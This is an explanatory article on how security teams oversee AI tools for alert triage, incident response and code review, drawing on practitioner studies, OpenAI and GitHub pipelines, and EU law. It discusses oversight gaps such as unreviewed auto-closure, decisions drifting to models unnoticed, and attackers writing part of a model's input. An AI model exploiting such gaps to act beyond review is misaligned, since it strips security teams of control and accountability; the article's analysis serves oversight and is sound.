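# Human oversight of AI tools in security work: code review, alert triage and incident response

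## What are AI-assisted security tools, and where does the human stand?

AI-assisted security tools are programs that use a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to help defend an organisation's computer systems. Security teams use them mainly to find flaws in code, sort the alerts that monitoring software produces, and help respond to attacks. Most teams also keep a person answerable for the result. That person's role varies between teams, and even between functions of the same tool. An analyst may approve every step or only read about the tool's actions afterwards.

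### Security work without AI

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that monitors an organisation's systems, investigates alerts and responds to attacks. An alert is a message from monitoring software that some activity matched a rule or looked unusual, such as a login from a country where the company has no staff. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual division of labour: Tier 1 analysts do the first sorting, Tier 2 analysts investigate incidents, and Tier 3 analysts do forensic work and search for intruders that no alert has revealed. According to practitioner reports cited in the survey, monitoring systems at big corporations take in tens to hundreds of billions of recorded events a day, which hundreds or thousands of detection rules then scan.

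Alert triage means deciding whether an alert can be closed or needs further investigation. The analyst looks up the account and the computer, searches the logs for what happened before and after, and records a disposition, such as dismiss or escalate. Often the quickest way to settle the matter is to ask the employee whose account it was. In *Meet Securitybot*, Dropbox called this one of the hardest and most time-consuming parts of monitoring, and admitted that some alerts got no follow-up. It built Securitybot, a simple bot without a language model, to do the asking. Soon after an alert fires, the bot messages the employee to ask whether they performed the action, stores the reply and later passes it to the security team.

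Most of this effort goes into harmless events. Ndichu and colleagues cite a measurement at one large site where about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack. At that rate, ten of every 100,000 alerts a SOC receives are real. A filter that catches all ten and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones would still leave analysts with about 1,010 alerts, about 99% of them false positives. Under such a load, analysts start to skim by severity score or suppress whole classes of alert, and they can miss a real threat among the alerts they skip. This is known as alert fatigue.

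Code review happens before software goes into use. To change shared code, a developer opens a pull request, a proposal that shows the lines to add and remove, and a colleague reads it before the change is merged. Security specialists can rarely read every pull request. Slack's *Moving fast and securing things* describes the workplace-messaging company when it had a little over 800 employees and put new code into production about 100 times a day. Its engineering staff was growing faster than its product security team, so Slack built a process that relied on developers to do much of the security work. goSDL, a questionnaire tool that can support such a process, asks developers whether they think the security team should be involved and whether their code changes any existing security controls, the trade publication SecurityWeek reported. It then generates a checklist for the project and opens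 two tickets, one for the developer and one for the security team.

Incident response begins when triage turns up what looks like a real attack. The team works out what the attacker reached and limits the damage through containment, such as isolating a computer or locking an account. It then removes the attacker's access, restores the affected systems and writes a report.

### Models, prompts, agents and skills

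A language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue whatever text it receives. It can summarise a log or classify a command as suspicious, but it can also produce false statements as fluently as true ones. Matthew Knight, OpenAI's head of security, said at the RSA security conference in May 2024 that a model asked for a list of CVEs (the public catalogue entries for known flaws) may invent some of them (Pluralsight, *How OpenAI is using their own AI in house for cybersecurity*, 2024).

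A prompt is the text given to a model, usually instructions followed by the material to work on. It influences the output but doesn't guarantee it. Slack's *Streamlining security investigations with agents* describes an early prototype for investigating alerts that sometimes cross-referenced evidence from different sources very well and sometimes jumped to a convenient or spurious conclusion. Rewriting the prompt to stress the need to question assumptions and check several sources helped somewhat, but the engineers concluded that "prompts are just guidelines".

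An agent is a language model that calls tools in several steps to carry out a task. A tool here is any function that the surrounding software makes available to the model, such as a log search. Slack's engineers built their prototype agent by connecting an existing coding agent to selected company data sources. The permissions behind the tools limit an agent more firmly than the prompt does. An agent with read-only access to logs may draw a wrong conclusion about an account, but it cannot lock the account.

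A skill is an instruction file that tells an agent how to do one kind of task. In *The Defender's Window*, a 2026 post on OpenAI's defences, the company's president, Greg Brockman, advises security teams to start with community-maintained skills for tasks such as security-focused code review. They can then write their own around their organisation's architecture, standards and playbooks. A skill is still text that goes into a model, so Slack's remark about prompts also applies to skills.

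### What happens if the person does nothing?

Vendors and security teams use "human oversight" for very different arrangements. Most of these arrangements can be sorted by what happens if the person does nothing. The table applies this test to a tool that has found a suspicious login.

| Arrangement | If the person does nothing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Nothing takes effect | The tool recommends locking the account, which stays open until an analyst agrees |
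| Human on the loop | The action takes effect and stands | The tool locks the account and notifies an analyst, who can unlock it |
| Full automation | The action takes effect and stands, and nobody has the job of watching | The tool locks the account and writes a line in a log |

The question clearly separates the first row from the other two. The second and third rows differ less, since the account ends up locked either way. The difference between them depends on whether somebody sees the action in time and can reverse it. If the analyst on duty never opens the notifications, the team has full automation in practice, even if its policy calls it something else.

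Putting a person in the loop also does not guarantee a safe default. An attacker can keep using an account while a proposal to lock it waits for approval. Ndichu and colleagues define an "uninvestigated rate" as the share of alerts on which nobody makes a decision. If such an alert is a real attack, the effect is much the same as dismissing it.

Dark Reading's *4 Ways to Handle AI Decision-Making in Cybersecurity* (2023) lists four arrangements, taken from the *Harvard Business Review*. The additional one is "human in the loop for exceptions", where the tool handles most cases alone and asks a person about the rest. The article's author, Dan Fein, favoured the more automatic arrangements because, he argued, approving every event would take more staff than many organisations can realistically have. His point about staffing is fair, but he was a vice-president at Darktrace, which sells autonomous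 response software, so he had an interest in making it. The do-nothing question has a mixed answer for the additional arrangement, because routine cases go ahead and exceptions wait.

It therefore makes more sense to ask where the human stands for each kind of decision than for a tool as a whole. The same product may need approval before it isolates a server but close familiar false positives without human review. Auto-closure is easy to overlook because nothing visible happens when an alert disappears, but it is still a decision that has taken effect.

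### Doing the work, deciding and answering for it

The do-nothing question is about who decides. That is separate from who does the work and who is accountable for the outcome, though people often confuse the three.

Suppose a login triggers an alert, and a bot gathers the account's login history, writes a summary and recommends dismissal. An analyst authorized to close alerts reads the summary and dismisses the alert. Two weeks later the login turns out to have been an attacker's, and the head of the SOC has to explain to management what went wrong. The bot did nearly all the work, but the analyst made the decision and the head of the SOC is accountable for the result.

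Each of these can move to a model without the others. Knight said that after OpenAI's engineers handle an incident, they can have a model write the first draft of the incident report from their chat, then edit it for accuracy. The model does the drafting, but the engineers still decide what goes into the report. Code review can work the same way. OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning over Code Quality and Security in GitHub Pull Requests* covers using a model to comment on the security of a change before a reviewer merges it. The reviewer can consider those comments but still decides whether to merge.

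If the team in the example switched on auto-closure for logins of this type, the tool would decide each case. The head of the SOC would still have the same explaining to do, and would also have to explain why the team had switched on auto-closure. Brockman describes OpenAI's own practice as one in which humans stay "responsible for the highest-impact decisions", which covers both making those decisions and answering for them. This leaves open who answers for the many smaller decisions that a tool makes by itself.

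### OpenAI's Slack bots of 2024

An early public example of such tools came from a company that makes the models. In 2024 OpenAI (2024) released the code of three bots that connect its models to Slack, with the stated aim of streamlining a security team's workflows. The newsletter issue tl;dr sec's *OpenAI's Security Bots, Slack's IMDSv1 ➡️ 2 Journey, the Kubenomicon* names Fotis Chantzis, Tiffany Citra and Harold Nguyen as their builders and sums up what each bot does:

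- The triage bot takes requests that arrive in a Slack channel and sends them to the right sub-team.
- The incident response bot chats with users who have been part of an incident alert.
- The SDLC bot (for "software development life cycle") decides whether a project merits a security review.

OpenAI had been using tools of this type for some time. In a 2023 conference talk, Karthik Rangarajan of OpenAI listed a bot for secure development, a bot for detection alerts and the sorting of questions in a security channel, according to tl;dr sec's *Prompt Injection Defenses, Security @ OpenAI, Microsoft's Deception Infrastructure*. The tasks were not new either, since Securitybot had asked employees a question after an alert and goSDL had asked developers about their projects. A language model adds the ability to handle free text, so an employee can explain in a sentence what they were doing and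 a bot can follow up.

Knight's conference talk shows how OpenAI's staff worked with such tools. In one use, the company collects data on unsafe configuration settings, and a chatbot asks the employee concerned whether the setting was intentional. The exchange is already in the ticket when an engineer reaches it, and the engineer continues from there. Pluralsight's *Improving cybersecurity with LLMs* (2024) reports another use, in which a model reads a whole history of typed commands or a log of remote logins, flags what looks suspicious and pages an engineer, who makes the decision.

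A customer story by Slack describes OpenAI collecting user feedback on its models' answers through thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions in Slack. The story presents this as a general practice and does not connect it with the security bots. It would only partly suit a routing bot, because a thumbs-down shows that a message went to the wrong team but not which team should have received it.

Knight also argued that using a model to sort inbound messages was safe and had "only upsides". An employee who rarely deals with the security team writes to a single "front door", and GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, classifies the message and forwards it. At worst, he said, the message still goes to an engineer, so a human looks at it even though no human routed it.

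For routing, the argument mostly holds. Every path ends with a person, and an error only delays a message until somebody forwards it, although that delay could do serious harm if the report is urgent. Knight also made a different argument for the log reading, which is that without a model these signals might go unused, since no analyst has time to read such logs line by line. If the model misses something, the team is about where it was before, as long as nobody starts to treat the absence of a page as proof that all is well.

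Neither argument covers a tool that can end a matter by itself. OpenAI also used models to sort submissions to its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. The model classified each submission as either a security issue that someone needed to look at or out of scope, and engineers then reviewed those that passed the filter. If the model marks a genuine report out of scope, someone will read it only if the team also checks the rejected submissions. The SDLC bot raises the same problem. If it wrongly classifies a project as needing no security review, the project goes ahead without one, and no engineer receives a misdirected message that would expose the mistake. Knight himself counted over-reliance among the known flaws of language models. In security work, this means accepting a tool's output without the checking that its error rate calls for, and it is hardest to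 notice when the output is a decision to take no action.

The bots are now dated. Anthropic's *Triage requests* explains how, by late 2026, a team can set up request routing in a Slack channel by pasting in two plain-language messages. The assistant then answers what it can, flags duplicates and routes the rest. Brockman says that AI triages almost all of OpenAI's initial security alerts before a person sees them, and that the company is increasingly connecting detections to bounded automatic responses. According to OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing*, agents also find, test and patch flaws in the company's code, while people review the consequential changes.

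## Why do security teams keep a person responsible?

Security practitioners give four main reasons for keeping a person responsible. A missed intrusion does far more harm than a needless check. The model lacks information about the organisation it is protecting. Attackers write part of the model's input. Somebody has to answer to customers, managers and regulators when something goes wrong. The last reason would hold even if the model rarely made mistakes, but the others depend on how often it errs and in what way.

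### What practitioners hand over and what they keep

The most detailed account comes from Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*. They interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026, and the interviews averaged 79 minutes. The participants were seven analysts, nine security engineers, six managers or security chiefs, and three red teamers, who test an organisation's defences by attacking it. All had used language models. Each participant listed possible uses on a digital whiteboard, placed them on a grid by impact and feasibility, and drew a flowchart of an ideal workflow. The interviewer then asked them to argue against their own design and to rate five risks, including invented output and over-reliance.

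The researchers identified 15 uses, which they sorted into six categories. The table shows most of them.

| Category | Uses | How practitioners judged them |
|---|---|---|
| Security engineering | Writing tools and detection rules | A quick start on code, but rules suffered when the model lacked product knowledge |
| Incident detection | Spotting anomalies in logs, recognising phishing emails | Low feasibility for anomalies; one team's phishing tool worked well |
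| Incident analysis | Alert triage, malware analysis, searching for hidden intruders | For triage, most wanted assistance and not automation |
| Incident response | Planning, carrying out actions, writing reports | Reports scored high on impact and feasibility; opinions on actions differed |
| Communication | Drafting text for executives and customers | Useful, but a modest gain |
| Knowledge | Summarising threat reports, explaining unfamiliar logs, training new staff | Almost everyone found the summaries helpful |

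Participants were happy to delegate work that is mainly reading and writing. One engineer's team was testing model-written incident reports at the time of the interview and later put them into production. Participants were less willing to delegate detection. "You cannot roll the dice when generating alarms", a red teamer said, meaning that the same log entry should produce the same alarm every time. Many participants thought a triage assistant with access to past cases would be feasible, but none of them had one, and only a minority would have trusted a model to make security decisions by itself.

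AI tools also make mistakes on the tasks that practitioners delegate most willingly. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Kramer and colleagues with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. Summaries that a model wrote alone often left out critical details or contained factual mistakes. Analysts who worked with the model could make the summaries more readable and consistent with less effort.

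Thurner and colleagues collected opinions and did not measure how well the models performed. Participants volunteered for a study about language models, so they were probably interested in them, and the researchers asked them to design a workflow around a model. The researchers also labelled a use as based on experience if a single participant had tried it, which the paper's reviewers warned can make a use look better established than it is. Models improved considerably between January 2025 and April 2026, so a task that looked infeasible in an early interview may have become feasible before the last one.

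*LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) analysed what analysts typed to GPT-4, whereas interviews depend on what people say about their work. From May 2023 to March 2024, 45 analysts at eSentire, a company that monitors other organisations' systems, sent the model 3,090 usable queries. In about 31% of the queries, analysts asked about commands, typically what a given command does. In another 22% they asked the model to write or improve text, and 11% were about code and scripts. Analysts asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious, in only about 4% of queries.

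Singh and colleagues conclude that most analysts want evidence from the model and prefer to make the decision themselves. A simpler explanation may be that there was little point in asking this model for a verdict. It had no access to the internet or the SOC's own systems, and company policy barred analysts from giving it confidential data. It could explain a command but could not check whether the account's owner ran that command every week. An explanation can also provide much of the verdict, as when an analyst learns that a command tries to log in without a password.

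Use of the tool was also very uneven. One analyst sent about 600 of the queries, while 34 of the 45 analysts were light users. The study has no data on whether the analysts' decisions became faster or more accurate. It is good evidence of what analysts did with an isolated chatbot in 2023, but weaker evidence of what they would do with an agent that can search the logs.

*Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 892 posts written between December 2022 and September 2025 on three Reddit security forums. Triage and incident response came up in 43% of the 325 posts that mentioned a use, but in only 18% of the posts about uses that practitioners had already adopted, behind scripting and queries (28%) and reporting (26%).

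Only five posts described full automation. In one of them, a security chief wrote that the company's system judged the severity of incidents, then isolated computers or disabled suspicious accounts by itself. Posters mostly praised the tools' capabilities and speed, but mostly criticized their reliability, security, cost and ability to work alone. One advised colleagues to treat the tool like an intern, who may gather information and raise a hand but not touch anything critical.

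The researchers could not verify who the posters were. They note that Reddit users tend to be keener on new technology than practitioners in general, which makes the caution in the posts more striking. The posts end in September 2025, so the small number about full automation is weak evidence of how common it is a year later.

### A missed attack costs more than a needless check

Most of the practitioners Thurner and colleagues interviewed wanted a model to lean towards false positives. An analyst can check a false alarm and discard it, but if the tool dismisses a real attack, the attacker stays in the network and nobody is looking for them. "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks," one security chief said. Conventional SOC work suffers mainly from false alarms, but as teams delegate more decisions, their main worry becomes the attacks a tool might dismiss.

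Missing an attack does more harm than escalating a false alarm, so it makes sense to escalate when in doubt. A tool can do that without a person. Practitioners sometimes also take this difference as a reason to have a person review the tool's dismissals, but it is one only if the reviewer catches attacks that the tool missed.

Leaning towards alarms also creates more work for analysts. In the earlier example of 100,000 alerts, a more cautious filter that wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones instead of 1% would leave analysts with about 5,010 alerts to read instead of 1,010, with the same ten attacks among them. At some point the extra alarms bring back the fatigue that the tool was supposed to relieve. The number of needless checks worth accepting to avoid one missed attack depends on the type of alert.

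In containment, erring on the side of caution can be the more harmful mistake. A SOC manager in the study pointed out that a wrong escalation may disrupt the business by blocking a legitimate partner's domain or isolating a critical server. Two analysts disagreed about whether a model should carry out such actions at all. One considered automated actions too risky, while the other worried more about acting late, since an administrator can unlock an accidentally locked account the next day.

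Both positions make sense, depending on the action. Locking an account is usually a nuisance for one employee, while isolating a server may stop a hospital's admissions. Considering the harm from mistakes gives a fairly clear answer for dismissing alerts, where the worst mistake is a missed attack. For responses, the team has to weigh the harm from a mistaken action against the harm from a slow response.

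### The model does not know the organisation

One SOC manager's model kept flagging the company's nightly backups as data theft. Large encrypted transfers in the middle of the night can look like data theft, and nothing in the model's input showed that the company had scheduled them. Anyone on the team would have recognised the backups immediately.

The example shows that general knowledge of attacks is not enough for triage, because the same log entry can be harmless at one company and alarming at another. A red teamer in the study said that general-purpose models cannot tell a false positive from a true positive without information about the environment in which the alarm occurred. An analyst who had tried such a model for triage also found it too generic for customers' systems.

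Teams can fix part of this problem by giving their models better data. About half of the participants blamed invented or mistaken output on missing context, and one engineer spoke of the SOC's inability to feed the model the correct data. A team could connect the tool to its backup schedule, server list and record of planned maintenance, but this is hard to do. Another engineer described customers who had bought many security products that did not work together, or had never switched them on. Almost all participants mentioned retrieval, in which software looks up relevant documents and adds them to the prompt, but only one reported using it.

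To supply such local knowledge, two doctoral researchers in a study by Hahn and colleagues spent six months with the SOC of a multinational company and built tools with its staff, including one that helps analysts write log queries. They began with the company's playbooks and a vendor's sample queries. After testing the tools, they added examples from their own fieldwork, and later analysts contributed real cases. The staff were sceptical at first but came to use the tools regularly. This was only one company, and it had two researchers available for the work, but the study suggests that teams can often narrow the gap in local knowledge.

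A tool will still lack some knowledge because nobody wrote it down. An analyst may remember that the finance team is moving to a new system this week, or may call a colleague to ask. A tool can ask some of these questions too, as Dropbox's bot did. Local knowledge can also mislead. A model that has learned to treat large transfers at night as routine may dismiss a real theft at the same hour. Human reviewers do not always have local knowledge either. A new analyst at an outside provider who watches dozens of customers may know no more about one customer's backups than the model does.

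Practitioners also doubted that a model could recognise a new kind of attack. An engineer argued that skilled groups use tools nobody has seen before, so a model has no data from which to identify them. A security chief, however, said that most attacks on their organisation over the past five to ten years had been much the same. Both can be right, because a model may handle common, familiar attacks well and fail on the rare one that matters most. That is a stronger reason to keep people available for unusual cases than to have them read the usual ones.

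Attackers also write some of the model's input, such as the text of an email, so they will cause some of its mistakes on purpose, although people fall for deception too.

### Somebody has to answer for the result

A security chief in the United States asked Thurner and colleagues whether the analyst, the SOC manager, the security chief or the vendor would be responsible if a model made a mistake. The chief then imagined telling a customer that ransomware had encrypted their files because of a model's error. The chief said customers would not care about the technology and that they "want accountability."

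The question of responsibility is especially pressing for managed SOCs, which monitor other companies' systems and employed ten of the 25 participants. Customers pay them partly to deal with attacks. A provider that blames its model after a breach still has to explain why it relied on the model.

This argument applies regardless of the model's error rate, but it doesn't require a person to approve every step. A head of security can be responsible for automatic alert closure, just as they are already responsible for the detection rules that determine which events become alerts. To do this, they need to know what the tool does and have the authority to change it or switch it off.

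Organisations do not always give them that knowledge. A SOC manager described how people start to skip the review because the tool has worked well so far, and the model gradually makes more of the decisions without anyone noticing. The organisation has then handed over decisions that nobody agreed to hand over. A security chief found that employees were forwarding data to private email accounts to put it into ChatGPT. Managers there are accountable for a use of AI that they may not know about.

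Naming a responsible analyst can also become a way of shifting blame. If a company expects an analyst to approve 400 recommendations in a shift and one turns out to be wrong, the record will show the analyst's name, even though the company never gave the analyst time to check. The manager who set that target should also answer for it. Participants told Thurner and colleagues that analysts feel less personally accountable when they share a decision with an AI system, so the analyst named on a ticket may not have felt responsible for the decision.

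A person who answers for a decision must be able to reconstruct how it was made, so many participants wanted the model's output to include reasons and sources. One engineer warned that a model can produce a persuasive argument for a wrong answer. A record of which searches the tool ran and what they returned is more useful than a well-written justification, because someone else can repeat the searches.

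### What law and standards require

Practitioners disagree about how much the law restricts automation. In the interviews, one analyst in the EU was convinced that there were no regulations, while an engineer there thought regulations were "showstoppers" for automation. Participants in the United States worried much less about regulation. The main European legal texts support neither extreme.

NIS2 is the EU's cybersecurity directive for organisations it classes as essential or important, such as energy suppliers and hospitals. Article 20 requires the management bodies of these organisations to approve the measures against cyber risk and oversee their implementation (*The NIS 2 Directive, Final Text*). Member states must ensure that these bodies can be held liable for infringements, and must require the members of these bodies to take training. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reads this as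 making those members personally accountable.

Article 20 of NIS2 makes the board answerable for security but leaves open how the work is done, so it does not require a person to look at individual alerts. A board could approve automatic closure of alerts as one of its measures, but it would then have to oversee it, which is difficult if nobody reports to the board on what the tool closes. Recital 57 of the directive (official text on EUR-Lex) describes the ability to share alerts and response actions rapidly and automatically as critical to defence.

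The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, comes closer to a right to human review. Its Article 22, *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, protects people from decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* lists the exceptions as explicit consent, necessity for a contract, and authorisation by EU or national law. Where an exception applies, the organisation must still have safeguards, which may include a right to human intervention.

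Most triage decisions probably fall outside Article 22. Closing an alert about a misconfigured server has no significant effect on any individual. Locking an employee's account for an hour affects somebody, but that would be hard to compare with a legal effect. It is different if a tool suspends an employee over suspected data theft, or shuts a customer out of a bank account for weeks. *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a legal commentary, says that a decision under Article 22 must involve some evaluation of the person, so a door that only compares fingerprints does not make one. It also explains that "solely" means there is no relevant human decision-making step. On that reading, a decision may still fall under Article 22 if an analyst clicks "approve" without considering the case.

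This is the wording of the GDPR as the EU adopted it in 2016. The European Commission proposed amendments in November 2025, so a team that relies on the details should check the version in force. Osborne Clarke's *General Data Protection Regulation and Digital Omnibus* (2025) marks the proposed amendments in the text.

The EU's AI Act explicitly requires human oversight only for systems that it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, providers will have to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The high-risk list includes safety components of critical infrastructure, but according to recital 55, components intended solely for cybersecurity do not count as safety components. A triage tool at an electricity company would therefore not be high-risk merely because it protects the computers that run the grid. Recitals help courts interpret a law but, unlike articles,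 are not binding.

In the United States, the best-known guide to incident response is SP 800-61r3, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2025. It consists of recommendations, so it does not by itself require a private company to have a person review anything.

None of these texts contains a general rule that a person must look at a security alert before a tool closes it. National laws, industry rules and customer contracts can add such a requirement, for example when a provider has promised its customers human analysis. But a team that has a person review every alert usually does so by choice, and should be able to explain what the review is for.

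### Too many alerts, and better models

Dan Fein's point about staffing is the most practical objection to human review. The security chiefs whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed spoke of billions of alerts a day and called automation essential. That figure is more plausible as a count of recorded events than of alerts that reach an analyst, but the objection holds for much smaller numbers. An analyst who spends five minutes on each alert can handle 96 in an eight-hour shift. A SOC with 100,000 alerts a day would need more than 1,000 analyst shifts a day to read them all.

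In a SOC with that workload, people could not read every alert carefully even without an AI tool. One of the security chiefs, whose company has more than 150,000 employees, had already automated part of the response to "impossible traveller" alerts, which fire when one account logs in from two distant places within an implausibly short time. A team described on Reddit lets a model assess frequent, low-impact alerts, and people review only the outliers.

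The argument from volume is convincing for this kind of alert. It is much weaker for rare decisions with serious consequences, because people have time to make those. It can also overlook the time spent correcting the model. Automation saves labour only if the corrections take less time than the original work. One Reddit poster reported that an LLM-based workflow had cut the average time to triage an alert from about 45 minutes to under two, but another complained of spending nearly four times as much effort on correcting the model as on handling incidents. Neither claim comes with data that anyone could check.

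Many interview participants wanted to adopt language models despite their concerns because they believed that attackers and rival companies were already using them. This competitive pressure explains why teams adopt the tools, but it doesn't show that the tools are ready.

Delegation may also make it harder to find competent reviewers later. Nath and colleagues point out that people learn to judge alerts by handling simple ones, which are the first that teams automate. An analyst in the interviews compared the likely loss of skill with the decline of map reading. However, a security chief reported that a model-based training system had made onboarding much faster and generated new exercises so that nobody could memorise the answers. It is unclear whether such training can replace years of practice with real alerts, so it may be sensible to let junior analysts work through some alerts that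 the tool could have closed.

Much of the case for human review depends on error rates, which change with every new model. A better model weakens that part of the case. If it misses fewer attacks than the analysts do, the serious harm a missed attack can do becomes a reason to rely on the model. If it can read the backup schedule, a colleague no longer has to explain the nightly transfers. One engineer said that over-reliance would not matter if the model never made mistakes, though no tool has reached that point.

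Such progress does not affect the argument from accountability. After a breach, the customer will still want to know who decided to trust the tool. A contract may let the company recover some of its losses from the vendor, but under NIS2 the company's own management still has to oversee its security measures. Even if no analyst read the alert, the head of security can answer the customer by showing how the team tested the tool, why the team let the tool close that type of alert automatically, and who was monitoring the results.

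## How are AI findings and patches reviewed in code?

A patch in a pull request takes effect only when someone merges it, so a person usually makes the final decision in code review. Before that, software now makes many of the smaller decisions, such as whether a finding is real, whether it repeats an older one and whether it is worth anyone's time. Even if a person approves every patch, the team may therefore never look at most of what its tools reported or dismissed.

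### One flaw from scan to retest

A flaw in Outline, an application in which colleagues write and share documents, shows what each step involves. *How to scan for vulnerabilities*, from the code-hosting company GitHub, describes this flaw and others that the company's security researchers found with a language model. Outline's function for adding groups to a document checked whether the user could edit the document, when it should have checked whether they could manage access to it. A user with only editing rights could therefore give a whole group administrator rights over the document, and if they belonged to that group, they became an administrator too. The example below follows the flaw through a pipeline like the one OpenAI built for its own systems, as if Outline were an OpenAI service.

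The scan starts from a threat model, which describes where attackers could get in, what data is sensitive and what each kind of user may do. In Codex Security, OpenAI's product for finding and fixing flaws, an agent drafts the threat model and the team can edit it, according to OpenAI's help page *Codex Security*. The reviewer decides whether the draft matches how people use the software. For Outline, the threat model should list different rights for editors and administrators. Without that distinction, the scan is less likely to flag the weak check.

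During triage, an agent reads the code around the finding and rates its severity. The reviewer receives the rating and the affected lines and decides whether the priority is right. OpenAI's staff spot-checked these ratings and revised the severity rubric when early labels were too broad.

Someone then has to decide whether two reports describe the same flaw. In Outline, the functions for adding and removing groups had the same weak check. Merging the two reports saves work, but if the merged report mentions only the function for adding groups, whoever writes the patch may not check the other. OpenAI paused routing findings to teams until it had improved how it removes duplicates, and its agents need approval before they write to the issue tracker.

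For runtime validation, an agent starts a copy of the application in an isolated environment, logs in as an ordinary editor and tries the attack. If the editor becomes an administrator, the agent saves the evidence and the finding counts as validated. OpenAI does not accept an argument from the source code alone as validation. If the application blocks the attack, the test disproves the finding, at least in that configuration. If the test fails to run properly, for example because a service it depends on is missing, the result is inconclusive. A reviewer who closes an inconclusive finding is treating a broken test as evidence that the code is safe. GitHub's researchers did this step by hand for Outline, and the attack worked exactly as the model's notes described.

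The validated finding then needs an owner. An agent uses ownership records and chat messages to match the affected service to a team, which decides whether to accept the finding. OpenAI warns that assigning a ticket doesn't mean its owner has acknowledged it, since the owner may never have opened it.

An agent also drafts the patch and tests it against the running application. It repeats the attack, which should now fail, and checks that normal use still works. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, the reviewer receives the patch, the tests, the commands to rerun them and a list of any findings the agent could not fix. The reviewer then decides whether the change is correct and whether to merge it.

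After a patch is merged, attackers can still exploit the flaw until the new code runs on every server. OpenAI's follow-up checks found that some merged patches had not reached all its machines. The pipeline therefore retests each finding after deployment and keeps it open if the retest fails or is inconclusive. OpenAI posts a comment on each confirmed fix but has left automatic reopening of tickets switched off, because a retest can also fail when deployment is slow. A person has to work out whether the patch is faulty or has not yet been fully deployed.

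### OpenAI's Defense Factory and its figures

OpenAI calls this pipeline its Defense Factory. It grew out of a 2026 "code red", a sprint that involved more than 250 people and covered more than 100 service areas. Teams closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day, before the list of systems and owners was complete. Agents wrote all the patches. OpenAI began with small batches and human review, and removed manual steps as results improved.

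| Result | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 37% | Findings that OpenAI identified as duplicates | How many findings there were, and whether any "duplicates" were separate flaws |
| 19.5% | Findings reproduced at runtime | What became of the findings that did not reproduce |
| 0.81% | False positives after runtime validation | What the percentage is a share of, and who established that a finding was false |
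| 90.6% | Ownership assignments that teams accepted | Whether the owner then did anything |
| 0.53% | Fixes rolled back | Fixes that stayed in place but were incomplete |

OpenAI gives no totals, so it is hard to tell how these percentages fit together. Suppose the scans produced 10,000 findings. If 19.5% is a share of all of them, agents reproduced 1,950. If it is a share of the 6,300 left after removing duplicates, agents reproduced about 1,230. The false-positive rate is also ambiguous. It could mean that 0.81% of the validated findings were wrong, or about 16 of 1,950, or it could mean that 0.81% of all harmless findings passed validation.

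The findings that did not reproduce matter more, because they make up about four-fifths of the total on either reading. Some were surely harmless, but others may be real flaws in services that the agents could not get running. OpenAI recognises the problem and says it worked through missing dependencies and configuration differences to distinguish findings that did not reproduce from tests that could not run. It keeps disproved and inconclusive results with the finding, but has not published how many of each there were. It also started with selected services that it could run repeatedly, so the published rates may overstate how well the method would work on older or messier systems.

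None of the five percentages measures recall. A pipeline could have a false-positive rate of 0.81% and still miss half the flaws in the code. A low rollback rate doesn't show that the fixes worked either, because teams roll back a patch when it breaks something, and an incomplete fix may break nothing. The totals also matter because OpenAI sells the tools it used and invites readers of these results to apply for access.

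### Where other designs place the person

OpenAI has published a figure closer to recall for Aardvark, the agent it renamed Codex Security in March 2026. *Introducing Aardvark* reports that the agent found 92% of the known and deliberately planted flaws in a set of test repositories, but does not give the number of flaws or repositories. Such flaws may also be easier to find than those that everyone has overlooked.

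Codex Security involves human reviewers late in the process. It tries to reproduce a suspected flaw before showing it to a reviewer, then attaches a proposed patch that the reviewer can turn into a pull request. It does not change the code by itself. Trying to reproduce flaws first spares reviewers many false positives, but they depend on the tool to select the findings worth reviewing.

OpenAI's own counts suggest that software usually decides whether a finding has been fixed. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) reports that by June 2026, Codex Security had scanned over 30 million commits (saved sets of code changes) in more than 30,000 codebases. Human reviewers had marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed, while software had determined that over 500,000 were fixed, or about seven for each one marked by a person. The larger count is weak evidence of completed repairs because OpenAI does not explain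 how the software decides. If a flaw no longer appears in a later scan, the developers may have repaired it or deleted the code, but the scan may also have missed it. GitHub's researchers warn that a second run of their own tool on the same code can produce entirely different results.

GitHub Security Lab gives its researchers more to read and does no runtime validation. *AI-supported vulnerability triage with the GitHub Security Lab Taskflow Agent* describes its first design, which starts from alerts by CodeQL, a program that searches code for risky patterns. Many of these alerts are false for reasons that a person sees quickly but that are hard to write as a rule. One common reason is that only trusted developers can trigger the dangerous code, because of a check that each project writes differently.

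The triage runs as a series of small tasks, each with a fresh prompt:

1. The model collects facts about the alert, such as who can trigger the code, and records the file and line number for each.
2. It goes through a list of common causes of false positives and rejects the alerts that match.
3. It writes a report from the notes, then checks the report for gaps and contradictions. The workflow dismisses reports that fail this check.
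4. It opens an issue, a ticket on GitHub, for a researcher to review.

The researchers used ordinary programs instead of the model to establish facts where they could, because the model had sometimes listed only some of the events that could trigger a piece of code. For one type of web flaw, they wrote the prompts to help the reviewer decide, and the resulting issue lists what makes an attack possible and what probably prevents it. Alerts that the model classifies as false also get an issue, labelled "FP", so a researcher can look at them. When a reviewer rejects a finding, later runs can use the recorded reason. The researchers found about 30 real flaws this way, and they review all output before reporting anything to a project.

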